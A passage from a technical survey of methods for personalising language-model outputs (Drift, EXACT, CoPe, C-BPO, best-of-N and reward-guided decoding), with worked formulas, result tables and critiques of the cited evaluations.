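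The last column and the last two rows are not part of Drift. They show that this user's preference for concise answers is mostly shared with other people, and that the user differs mainly in disliking warmth. Rescaling the last row would give weights of 0.30 for concision and −0.95 for warmth. Drift adds its weighted scores to those of a language model, which may already favour brevity because most people do. It therefore risks counting the shared preference twice. Correcting this would require other people's comparisons, which Drift does not use.

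Fixing the length of the weights also discards information about their reliability. A user with one comparison gets weights of the same length as a user with 50, so nothing pulls a user with little data back towards the baseline. A separate setting controls how strongly the weights affect the output, but it is the same for everyone.

Kim and colleagues derive their rule from the Bradley–Terry model, arguing that a larger reward gap always makes the observed choice more probable. This argument is sufficient for one comparison. With several, widening a gap that is already large barely improves the Bradley–Terry loss, but it raises Drift's total as much as widening a small one. They found logistic regression less stable with few examples, but they trained it on single responses labelled good or bad, while PReF applies it to the differences between the responses in each pair.

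The test of Drift on real people used the six PRISM participants with more than 50 comparisons each. For one of them, Drift predicted about 70% of held-out choices after 50 examples, while reward models trained on each participant's data alone stayed close to chance. Drift's weights can also be easy to interpret. For example, a participant who used chatbots only for language learning had a high weight for "concise" and low weights for "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb". But the comparison didn't include a pooled reward model, so it's unclear how much of Drift's accuracy comes from preferences specific to each user.

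*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) selects attributes instead of weighting them. For each of a user's past comparisons, it looks for the three attributes, out of 42, that most raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one when they appear together in the prompt. It adds them one at a time, so it tries 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 combinations instead of all 11,480 possible sets of three. When the user sends a new prompt, EXACT finds the most similar earlier prompt and adds the attributes selected for that prompt to the new one.

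In the example, "concise" would be the attribute chosen for comparisons 1 and 2. In comparison 3, both attributes count against the response the user chose. Drift can give "warm" a negative weight, but EXACT can only include an attribute or leave it out, so it needs a separate attribute, such as "direct", to represent a preference for less warmth.

Yu and colleagues choose attributes separately for each prompt because tastes vary with the subject. They describe an annotator who preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne and flowing prose for last-minute study tips. With only one choice on each subject, the annotator could also have been inconsistent, but retrieving attributes for each prompt predicted choices better than using a single fixed set with all three language models they tried.

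On PRISM, EXACT correctly predicted about 66% of choices with each model, compared with 56% to 61% for Drift and 55% to 59% for a model given the user's past choices in its prompt. These figures need confirmation. Each run tested on only about 40 comparisons, a fifth of the roughly 20 from each of ten users. With so few, chance alone should move the accuracy by about seven points from one sample of users to the next, yet the reported standard deviations over three samples are all about one point or less.

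### Whose preferences the default represents

In all these methods, the run without information about the user stands in for the population baseline. Zhao and colleagues explicitly treat an empty history as a "reference user" with no individual preferences. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) uses the same subtraction to decide which tokens to emphasize in training, and describes the difference as the causal effect of the user's description under the model. That is accurate for the model, but it doesn't show that the default matches people in general, or that a real person who fits the description differs from them in the same way.

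In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) directly compared GPT-6-sol's answers with the public's on eight policy questions from Korean national surveys. When the model had no description of a citizen, its answers differed from the public's by an average of 41 percentage points. On a question about climate technology, it took the same side every time, while the public split 51 to 49. Part of that gap arose because Jang and colleagues had the model always give its most likely answer, which tends to produce unanimity. The log-probabilities that Context Steering uses could be less extreme.

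Adding demographic details reduced the average gap to 30 points, so the descriptions carried some information. But the simulated citizens did not reproduce the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. They were also too uniform. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaire, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents. A contrast built on such descriptions would give people in the same group much the same deviation, often in the wrong direction.

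The older and much smaller Mistral-7B barely changes its predictions when the prompt describes a different respondent. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in the prompt, and the predicted opinions moved by less than 2% of their distance from real American survey answers. The figure was 3.9% for a version tuned to follow instructions. These small shifts did not reliably bring the predictions closer to the answers of the group described in the prompt, so amplifying them would mostly amplify error.

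Both studies concern political and social opinions. The default might be closer to the average taste in chatbot responses, since developers train models on people's comparisons of such responses. The study behind Community Alignment gives reason to doubt this, because the values expressed in the tested models' responses matched fewer than half of people's preferences.

A model's response to information about a user also depends on how that information is worded. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that different cues to the same identity lead to different personalised answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) finds that signalling identity through a name or an interview format produces less stereotyped text than stating it outright. Two descriptions of the same person can therefore produce different deviations from the baseline. A user's own past choices, as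 used in Drift and EXACT, are a safer source than a demographic label, although those methods still depend on how the model interprets attributes such as "concise" or "emotional".

A description of the user also introduces a topic. He and colleagues point out that "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes all text about science and technology more likely, whatever its level. So when they use Context Steering to infer what a text implies about its writer, they subtract a run with the opposite description instead of an empty one. User histories have the same problem. *Less Is Personal* (2026) notes that a user's profile can help simply by providing a useful example of the task, so it also compares the user's profile with matched profiles from other users.

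Some of the benefit depends on having the right person's history. In *APeB* (2026), three models predicted which product a shopper bought. The shopper's own history raised accuracy substantially, while a different shopper's history left it close to the level with no history. However, a random shopper's history usually also covers different products. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found that category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's. They also found that a model trained with histories is a poor baseline when it runs without one. Removing the history only at evaluation made its benefit appear to be 4.8 percentage points, but the gain over a model trained without histories was 2.3 points.

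How much a poor default matters depends on the contrast weight λ. The run without the description has a total weight of 1 − λ in the score, so if the default differs from the true population baseline by e for some response, that response's score is off by (1 − λ)e. The error is zero at λ = 1, where the default has no weight, but it is −19e at REAR's λ = 20. A score with this error may still pick responses that follow an explicit instruction, as the PrefEval results suggest, but it does not measure how a user differs from other people.

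Measuring that difference requires data from other people. One option is to run the model with many real users' histories and subtract the average log-probability, much as Li, Dong and colleagues do with shoppers. This takes one pass per history, and the result still depends on how the model interprets each one. Real answers, where they exist, may be a better baseline. Robbani compared predictions with survey results for groups defined by age and party, using a measure of distance between distributions. The model's predictions were 0.300 from the survey results, and predictions read from its internal activations were 0.211 away. The average of other groups' real answers to the same question was only 0.133 away, even though it used no information about the group.

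## Learning a user's preferences from their past writing

Many services have no comparisons from a user, only texts that the user wrote, such as reviews, posts or headlines. Such a history has one text per prompt and no rejected alternative, so the Bradley–Terry loss has nothing to compare the text with. CoPe, which Bu and colleagues published in June 2025, uses a generic model's output as the missing alternative, while C-BPO, which Ma and colleagues published in May 2026, uses other people's writing.

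### Contrasting a personal model with a generic one

In its main tests, CoPe starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, and takes four steps:

1. Tune an adapter on many other users' texts, so that the model learns the task.
2. For each test user, continue tuning the adapter on that user's own texts.
3. Tune it again with DPO, treating the user's texts as chosen responses and synthetic texts as rejected ones.
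4. When writing for the user, compare the personal model's probability for each possible next token with that of the model from step 1.

Stopping after step 2 gives an earlier method called OPPU, the plain personal adapter that CoPe has to beat.

In step 4, CoPe picks the token with the highest value of log π_user − α log π_base. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far, and α controls how much a high generic probability counts against a token. As noted earlier, any α below 1 gives the same ranking as a contrast weight of λ = 1 / (1 − α), because

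log π_user − α log π_base = (1 − α) · [log π_base + (1 / (1 − α)) · log(π_user / π_base)].

The positive factor in front does not affect the ranking. Bu and colleagues use α = 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones, so λ is 1.43 and 1.11, compared with REAR's default of 20.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same link between log-ratio rewards and contrastive decoding (choosing tokens by comparing two models), but its α scale is reversed, so α = 1 means ordinary writing.

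CoPe's cut-off for implausible tokens is a tenth of the personal model's highest probability. Suppose there are three candidates for the next word:

| Word | Personal model | Generic model | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.69 | −0.59 | −0.54 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.20 | −0.74 | −0.51 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | −3.91 | −2.53 | −1.84 | 3.00 |

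At α = 1, C has the highest score because the personal model is 20 times as likely as the generic one to produce it. But the personal model gives C a probability of only 0.02, which is below the cut-off of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so C is removed and B wins. At α = 0.2, A wins. B overtakes A at α = 0.285, so CoPe would output B with its setting for short texts and A with its setting for long ones.

The cut-off rarely matters at those settings. A token below it is less than a tenth as likely as the personal model's most likely token. To outscore that top token, its probability under the generic model must be lower than the top token's by a factor of more than 10^(1/α), which is about 2,150 at α = 0.3 and ten billion at α = 0.1. The low α therefore keeps out most odd words, and the cut-off is a safeguard for stronger contrasts.

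### Which generic model to subtract

Bu and colleagues describe the denominator in general terms as the original base model, but their experiments use the model from step 1, so the contrast does not reflect the task itself.

In one example from the CoPe paper, a journalist's headline ends with the tag "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's headline includes the tag, but the plain adapter's does not. Suppose the untuned model gives the tag a probability of 0.001, the model tuned on other journalists gives it 0.05, and the personal model gives it 0.10. The log-ratio is log 100 = 4.61 against the untuned model but only log 2 = 0.69 against the tuned one. The difference, 3.91, comes from habits the journalist shares with colleagues.

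On headlines, Bu and colleagues got the worst results with the untuned model as the denominator and the best with the model tuned on other users. The personal adapter from step 2 did about as well as the latter. That is harder to explain, because using the adapter as the denominator cancels everything it learned by imitating the user and leaves only what DPO added. The benefit on this task may not depend much on separating the user from other people, but CoPe's total gain on headlines is so tiny that the result may mean very little.

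### Training against synthetic negatives

DPO needs a rejected response for each prompt in the user's history. Bu and colleagues avoid using other users' texts for this, partly for privacy. They sample three responses from the model tuned on other users, compute each one's log-ratio with α = 1, and keep the lowest as the negative. The loss is

−log σ(β · [r(user's text) − r(negative)]),

where r is the log-ratio added up over all the tokens in a text. If the three samples have log-ratios of 1, −2 and −5, the last becomes the negative. If the user's own text has a log-ratio of 4, the gap is 9. With β = 0.05, the setting for long texts, the model gives the user's text a 61% chance of being the preferred one, so there is still plenty to learn. With β = 3, the setting for short texts, even a gap of 1 gives 95%, and a gap of 9 leaves practically no training signal.

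Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, object to this way of choosing negatives. They argue that the least likely response is often trivially easy to tell from the preferred one, and that a log-ratio may have little to do with what the user values. Their alternative starts from an external measure of quality, q, such as ROUGE or a language model's rating. They estimate how much one DPO update on a pair improves average quality:

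improvement ≈ Cβ · (1 − σ(z)) · (w⁺q⁺ − w⁻q⁻).

C is a positive constant. Each w is the ratio of the current model's probability for a response to the reference model's, and z is β times the current gap in log-ratios. The estimate assumes that the gradients for different responses are nearly perpendicular and equally long. At the start of training, both w's are 1 and z is 0, so the improvement is proportional to the quality gap, q⁺ − q⁻.

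Jin and colleagues describe CoPe as choosing both responses in the pair by log-ratio, but CoPe's preferred response is always the user's real text. If q is ROUGE measured against that text, q⁺ is 1, its maximum, so by their formula every CoPe pair initially points in the right direction. Their objection still holds in part, because the sample with the lowest log-ratio may be a less useful negative than another sample. Their method, GAP-DPO, improved on standard versions of DPO in their tests. But choosing pairs by a quality measure also trains the model towards that measure, so a higher score on it is weaker evidence than a higher score on an independent measure.

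In *CARD*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort users into clusters by writing style and tune an adapter for each cluster. The cluster model answers the same prompt as the user, and its answer becomes the rejected response. Because this answer covers the same subject in the style of similar people, the main remaining difference should be the individual's own style, whereas a randomly chosen text would usually differ in subject as well.

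### How much CoPe improves the writing

Bu and colleagues tested CoPe on the 100 users with the longest histories in each of five tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP. These users' histories average from about 260 texts for Reddit posts to about 1,300 for abstracts, so the results say little about people with short histories. The ROUGE-L scores were:

| Task | Untuned model | Tuned on other users | Plain personal adapter | CoPe | Gain over the plain adapter |
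|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.021 |
| Product reviews | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 | 0.012 |
| Reddit posts | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| News headlines | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.002 |
| Paper titles | 0.324 | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 | 0.007 |

CoPe's average relative gain is 10.57% over the model tuned on other users and 5.67% over the plain adapter. Most of the gain over the model tuned on other users comes from the three long-text tasks, which improved by an average of 16.33%. The headline and title tasks improved by an average of 1.9%. The paper gives 3.89%, but that is the sum of the two tasks' gains.

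The absolute gains are small. For 14-word headlines, the gain of 0.002 is roughly one more matching word in every 36 headlines. The plain adapter's headline score is 0.182 in the main results and 0.181 in a later test of CoPe's components, a difference half the size of the gain. For a 160-word abstract, the gain of 0.021 is about three more matching words.

In the component test, both parts of CoPe helped on abstracts. Contrasting the two models alone raised ROUGE-L from 0.218 to 0.232, DPO alone raised it to 0.230, and the two together raised it to 0.239. The gains were larger with other language models. CoPe scored 0.261 against 0.202 for the plain adapter with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.233 against 0.163 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

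For long texts, CoPe's decoding includes a strong penalty on repeated tokens, set at 7.0. For short texts the penalty is set at 1.0, which has no effect. Bu and colleagues do not say whether the competing methods used the same penalty. If those methods did not, some of CoPe's gain on long texts reflects less repetition rather than better personalisation.

Evidence on the plain adapter, CoPe's starting point, is also mixed. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), two methods that fine-tune a model for each user scored 0.204 and 0.202 on abstracts, slightly below the 0.206 of a model with no personalisation. In Song and colleagues' tests, the plain adapter raised ROUGE-1 from 0.331 to 0.382 on abstracts, but only from 0.292 to 0.295 on reviews. The choice of users may explain part of the disagreement, since CoPe's test users had unusually long histories.

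Past records contain some personal information that carries over to new requests. For two classification tasks, Sui and colleagues derived changes to a model's internal states that would improve its predictions on a user's past records. These changes also tended to help with that user's new requests, more than changes derived from other people's records with matching labels.

A personal adapter can also fit a user's past style so tightly that the model stops responding to instructions that conflict with it. For example, a person who writes chatty reviews may still want a formal complaint letter. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) therefore tests the plain adapter only on requests without style instructions. CoPe starts from such an adapter and exaggerates its differences from the generic model, so it could make this problem worse.

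ROUGE may miss some of what personalisation changes. On headlines, Song and colleagues' cluster adapters alone raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.146 to 0.148, but raised people's ratings by 73%. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of how closely a text resembles the user's own writing, because people rated the full method's paper titles 10.5% higher than the authors' own titles.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) compared ROUGE with two other measures on LaMP headlines. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.64 with a measure of semantic similarity, but only 0.10 with scores from a language model that had seen the user's history. The paper concludes that the language model judges personal style poorly, but the low correlation alone cannot show whether the language model or ROUGE is inaccurate.

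### Describing how a user differs from others

Before C-BPO, two related methods used other people's writing to tell a language model how a user differs from those people. Both generate product reviews without changing the language model's own weights.

DPL, from Qiu and colleagues, describes in words how a user differs from other users. On book reviews, adding some of the user's past reviews to the prompt raised ROUGE-1 from 0.271 to 0.324, and DPL raised it to 0.332. Choosing the comparison users carefully contributed little, since picking them at random gave 0.330. DPL's advantage over a model without user information was larger for the half of users whose reviews were furthest from the average.

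In *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) let the model choose which kinds of difference to describe, instead of limiting it to writing, emotional and semantic style. A second pass then filters out invalid differences. With an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, ROUGE-1 on book reviews rose to 0.339, from DPL's 0.329 in this comparison. A reasoning model of the same size scored 0.336, so the extra reasoning did not help on this measure.

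DEP, the method in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, represents the differences between users as vectors. A small network compresses the vectors for a user's reviews and for how those reviews differ from other people's reviews of the same products, and the results become part of the language model's prompt. DEP scored far higher than DPL with a model of the same size, but only DEP trains on the task.

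Removing parts of DEP gives a better idea of what the differences contribute. The prompt contained the text of the user's past reviews in every case, and the measure was METEOR, a word-overlap score that also credits related words:

| Vectors added to the prompt | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's history only | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| Differences only | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
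| Both | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

The differences help a little when the model also has the user's history, and they are a poor substitute for it.

### Other people's texts as negative examples

C-BPO trains on other people's texts as well as the target user's. DPO can't do this directly because it needs two responses to the same prompt, and two users have rarely written about the same thing. Ma and colleagues therefore build on methods that learn from single texts labelled good or bad. They label the target user's texts good and a sample of other users' texts bad.

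Let r be a text's reward, defined as β times the log of the ratio between the text's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model. Let δ be a reference point that separates good scores from bad ones. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a good text and −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one. The user's texts count as good and everyone else's as bad, so training raises the probability of the user's texts and lowers the probability of the others.

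The difficulty is preference overlap, because this training also penalises the qualities that the user shares with other people.

The correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a set of techniques for data in which developers know that some examples are good but have no labels for the rest. Ma and colleagues treat other users' texts as the unlabelled part. Suppose a share ω of those texts could just as well have come from the target user. The average loss from labelling all of them bad is then a mixture:

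L_others = ω · L_own + (1 − ω) · L_different.

L_own is the average loss from labelling the user's own texts bad, and it stands in for the loss on the texts that resemble them. L_different is the loss on the texts that really do differ from the user's, which is the part worth training on. Solving for L_different and adding the ordinary loss on good examples, L_good, gives C-BPO's objective:

L = L_good + max(0, L_others − ω · L_own) / (1 − ω).

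If L_others is 0.9, L_own is 1.2 and ω is 0.4, the shared texts contribute 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 to the 0.9. The remaining 0.42 comes from the other 60% of texts, so their average loss is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70. Without the correction, the objective would use 0.9.

The correction pushes other people's texts down harder, because their loss counts 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as much as before. But minimising the objective also means making L_own larger, which pushes the user's own texts up with a weight of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, in addition to the push from L_good. Qualities that appear in both sets of texts get pushed in both directions, so the extra upward push protects them.

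The max(0, …) keeps the corrected loss from going below zero, which could otherwise happen because L_own has no upper limit. It may take effect early in training. Suppose ω is 0.4, all the user's texts score the same amount above δ, and all the other texts score that same amount below it. The corrected loss reaches zero when the model assigns each text to the right side with only about 65% confidence. After that, other people's texts have no effect unless the gap narrows. This protects against over-training on the negatives but also limits what the model can learn from them.

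The mixture is only an approximation, because positive-unlabelled learning assumes that each unlabelled example is either good or bad, whereas every review by another person has some qualities that the user shares and some that the user doesn't. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and reinterpret ω as a correction for shared features.

To estimate the overlap ω, they convert the texts to vectors and train a classifier to recognise the target user's. They then divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on texts by the user that were held out of training. Averages of 0.30 and 0.75 would give an overlap of 0.4. One weakness is that the classifier could recognise a user by subject. Someone who reviews only horror films would then seem to have little in common with other reviewers, even if they all write alike.

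### What the correction adds

Ma and colleagues compared C-BPO with two standard methods for learning from good and bad labels, KTO and BCO, which use other people's texts without the correction. All three normally train on equal numbers of texts from the target user and from others. With the same Mistral model and tasks as in CoPe's main tests, the ROUGE-L scores were:

| Task | Plain personal adapter | KTO | BCO | CoPe | C-BPO |
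|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.269 |
| Product reviews | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.154 |
| Reddit posts | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| News headlines | 0.182 | 0.173 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.198 |
| Paper titles | 0.454 | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.461 | 0.481 |

Adding other people's texts as plain negatives often made the model worse. KTO scored below the plain adapter on four of the five tasks, and BCO did so on three. This is the clearest evidence for preference overlap. C-BPO beat BCO on every task, by 0.006 to 0.038. C-BPO also tracks the reference point differently from BCO, but that should matter less when the two sets of texts are the same size.

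C-BPO also beat CoPe on every task except Reddit posts, where CoPe led by 0.002 in ROUGE-L but trailed in ROUGE-1. C-BPO's average relative gain in ROUGE-L was 5.7%. This comparison is less reliable than the one with BCO. The scores for CoPe and the plain adapter match those in CoPe's own paper to the third decimal place, so Ma and colleagues probably copied them, and differences between the two set-ups, such as the repetition penalty, could account for part of the gap. The largest gain, on abstracts, is unusual because C-BPO's ROUGE-L is 0.030 higher than CoPe's but its ROUGE-1 is only 0.006 higher. This means C-BPO uses few additional matching words but puts more of the matching words in the same order as the user did.

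Ma and colleagues also varied how similar the negative examples were to the user's own texts. KTO and BCO did much worse with similar negatives than with random ones, as expected from the overlap argument. C-BPO improved on the plain adapter in each case and gained most when the negatives were very different. The best ω was higher for similar negatives and lower for different ones, and the estimated ω for random negatives was close to the best.

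Another test measured how training on one user changed the model's probabilities for texts by similar users. BCO lowered these probabilities considerably, while C-BPO kept them higher and more stable. This is more direct evidence that the correction preserves what users share, because it doesn't depend on ROUGE.

In an experiment by Ma and colleagues with the 40 users who had the longest histories, more negative examples helped only when the model had enough of the user's own texts to learn from. Using 1.5 negatives for every text by the user gave worse results than using equal numbers when the model learned from less than about half of each history, and better results when it learned from more.

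Unequal numbers of positives and negatives can also distort the reference point, δ. If the user's texts have an average reward of 1 and the negatives −1, the midpoint is 0, but the average over a batch with 1.5 negatives per positive is −0.2. C-BPO therefore keeps a separate running average for each group and sets δ halfway between them. Without this step, training with extra negatives on a short history did worse than the plain adapter.

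C-BPO needs other users' raw texts whenever it trains a personal adapter, which Ma and colleagues list as a privacy risk and an obstacle to training on a user's device. CoPe needs other users' texts only once, to tune the generic model, and can then create its negative examples without them. A service that can't store user histories centrally may therefore prefer CoPe despite its lower scores.

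## Producing answers with a personal score

A personal reward only ranks responses that already exist. To produce answers with it, developers can leave the language model unchanged and use the score to choose among its responses or steer its writing, or they can train the model on the score.

### Picking a draft or steering each word

Best-of-N is the simpler way to use a personal score without changing the language model. The language model writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The benefit grows slowly with N. If the drafts' true scores follow a normal distribution and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best draft is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean with 5 drafts, 2.04 with 30, and 2.51 with 100. Getting twice the gain of 5 drafts takes about 60 drafts. The model can generate the drafts in parallel, but total computation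 still rises with N, and the user sees nothing until the last draft is complete.

Reward-guided decoding writes a single response and consults the reward at every step. For each of the k likeliest next tokens v, it computes

log π(v | x, text so far) + w · r_u(x, text so far plus v)

and adds the token with the highest total. The number w sets the strength of the guidance. It multiplies the user's whole reward, whereas the contrast weight λ multiplies only the deviation inside that reward. Suppose a reply could begin with "Hello", which has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.2, or "Hey", with a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1.0. With w = 0.5 the totals are −0.41 and −0.70, so the reply begins with "Hello". With w = 1 they are −0.31 and −0.20, and it begins with "Hey". CoPe's decoding works similarly, except that its reward comes from the probabilities of two language models.

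Guided decoding avoids generating drafts that will be discarded, but it calls the reward model far more often. A 200-token answer with ten candidates per step needs 2,000 scores, and each step has to wait for the one before. Guided decoding also requires scoring unfinished responses, although most reward models learn only from complete ones.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of answers

Most studies of personal rewards report held-out pairwise accuracy. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether that figure predicts how well a reward guides a language model. They defined policy accuracy as the share of unseen comparisons in which the full decoding score, including the language model's own probabilities, ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. On the Reddit summaries, with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters,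 the two measures came apart:

| Method | Accuracy of the reward alone | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small separate networks per user, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model with no reward | – | 64.6% |

Across three sizes of language model, Kendall's τ between the two measures was 0.08 to 0.31. This statistic is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.31, the two measures put a random pair of methods in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. LoRe worked well in the decoding test, but every other personal reward tested there ranked responses worse than the language model did by itself.

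On PRISM, the pooled reward had a policy accuracy of 64.5% at every model size. Only VPL beat it, and only with the two smallest language models. These figures come from one test comparison for each of 139 users, so differences of a few points mean little.

Policy accuracy still measures ranking. To measure writing, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the LaMP task of writing titles for researchers' abstracts. The chosen response in each comparison is the researcher's own title, and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. Because the real title exists, they could also compare it with what each system wrote:

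| Method | Accuracy of the reward alone | ROUGE-1, 0.5-billion model | ROUGE-1, 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward and no examples | – | 0.403 | 0.455 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 0.414 | 0.460 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 0.414 | 0.460 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 0.351 | 0.411 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 0.409 | 0.458 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 0.310 | 0.376 |
| Eight of the user's comparisons in the prompt, picked at random | – | 0.382 | 0.474 |
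| Eight similar comparisons in the prompt | – | 0.400 | 0.489 |

The pooled reward and LoRe produce equally good titles, even though their ranking accuracy differs by 19 points. Of the two versions of LoRe, the more accurate one produced worse titles on average, but its results varied widely between training runs. Across all the methods, ranking accuracy was slightly negatively correlated with ROUGE-1 at each of four model sizes.

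Plain examples in the prompt beat every reward-guided method when the language model had at least 3 billion parameters, while smaller models did better with a reward. At 7 billion, examples chosen for their similarity to the new abstract scored almost 0.03 higher than the best reward-guided method. This result is important for the methods in this field because putting examples in a prompt requires no training. But the experiment didn't test another researcher's examples, so part of the gain may come from showing the model what an academic title looks like.

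With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pooled reward, LoRe and the averaged per-user networks all scored 0.4547, probably because the decoded titles were almost the same whichever reward guided them. If so, the experiment shows that guidance at this strength barely transmits a user's taste, and it is weaker evidence about what the rewards had learned. The ranking task is also easy to solve without knowing the user, because a reward model can match a title to its abstract. Rezk and colleagues had to rewrite PReF to score single responses, and they ruled out best-of-N because of its delay, so their findings apply only to guided decoding.

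They also showed that a common form of evaluation can hide these failures, because a reward model used to guide the writing will nearly always score the result above unguided output. When each reward model scored its own guided output against unguided output, the pooled reward scored the guided output higher 99.9% of the time. GenARM, a pooled reward trained to score individual tokens, did so 99.8% of the time with the largest language model, even though its titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 than unguided ones.

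### Why best-of-N can fail to improve

In May 2026, *Test-Time Personalization* examined the method Rezk and colleagues had left out. A 4-billion-parameter language model, with some of the user's past texts in its prompt, wrote 30 drafts for each request. Reward models learned to predict each draft's ROUGE score against the text the user actually wrote. One reward model learned from all users' data, and others each learned from a single user's data. The tests covered the users with the longest histories, 30 in each of two LaMP tasks and 20 in each of three LongLaMP tasks.

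A perfect selector, which sees the user's real text, needed only five to ten drafts to beat a language model fine-tuned on the user. The learned reward models performed far worse than this selector. On paper titles, the pooled model chose no better than chance. On product reviews, the user-specific models did worse than the pooled one.

The diagnosis starts from the correlation ρ between predicted and true scores. If the relationship is roughly linear, a draft whose predicted score is z standard deviations above average has a true score about ρz standard deviations above average. The highest predicted score among 30 drafts is about 2.04 standard deviations above average. With ρ = 0.5, choosing that draft gains 1.02 standard deviations in true score, as much as a perfect selector gains from four drafts. With ρ = 0 there is no gain, and with a negative ρ, extra drafts make the answers worse.

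An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. The paper says that a user's reward model has collapsed if its correlation for that user is below 0.1, usually because it gives nearly every draft the same score. It counts a prompt as hacked if the correlation among that prompt's drafts is negative. If α is the share of collapsed users, β is the share of hacked prompts among the rest, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on sound and hacked prompts, the effective correlation is

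(1 − α) · [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|].

For the pooled model on paper titles, this is 0.83 × (0.54 × 0.300 − 0.46 × 0.261) = 0.035. The model therefore captures only 3.5% of the improvement available to a perfect selector. The same calculation explains the result on product reviews:

| Task | Reward model | Collapsed users | Hacked prompts | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles | Pooled | 17% | 46% | 0.035 |
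| Paper titles | One per user | 7% | 37% | 0.090 |
| Paper titles | One per user, probabilistic | 0% | 22% | 0.307 |
| Product reviews | Pooled | 0% | 4% | 0.462 |
| Product reviews | One per user | 25% | 19% | 0.162 |
| Product reviews | One per user, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.757 |

"Hacked" is too strong a word for many of these prompts. Random scores would correlate negatively on half of them, so 46% looks more like noise than a systematic bias toward bad titles.

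A reward model can also look good overall by predicting which prompts are easy. But predicting that one article will get a better headline than another doesn't help to choose between two headlines for the same article. On headlines, the ordinary user-specific model's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the true scores, but its choices among 30 drafts were only 8% better than random ones.

### The probabilistic repair

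The paper's remedy is a user-specific model that predicts both a score μ and a variance σ² for each draft. With y as the true score, it minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y) / σ². For an error of 0.1, the gradient is 10 if the predicted variance is 0.01 and 2.5 if it is 0.04. The model can therefore raise the variance on examples it can't predict, which reduces their influence on its other predictions. The first term of the loss keeps it from raising the variance everywhere. A second loss widens the gaps between the predicted scores of the better drafts. The model uses only μ to choose a draft, because rules that also used the variance did no better.

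On headlines, random choice scored about 0.128 and ordinary squared error scored 0.139. Using the variance alone gave 0.156, and adding the ranking loss to it gave 0.179. Adding the ranking loss to squared error brought no improvement. Across all five tasks, the repaired model achieved between 51% and 84% of a perfect selector's gain, and on three of them it outperformed a language model fine-tuned on the user.

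The method needs a lot of data about each person. Using half of each user's history cut the headline score from 0.179 to 0.141, and using a tenth cut it to 0.130, practically no better than chance. The method is therefore unsuitable for someone who has answered only a dozen questions. A prompted language model is not a good substitute either. A model that read a description of the user and compared headlines in pairs agreed with the ROUGE ranking 49.9% of the time.

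A contrastive reward might also protect against collapse, though the paper did not test this. If a personal model learns only how a user deviates from a pooled score, a user whose deviation can't be learned still gets the pooled ranking instead of a constant score. That would have helped on product reviews, where the pooled model was good, but not on titles, where it was useless.

### A small ranker that reads the generator's states

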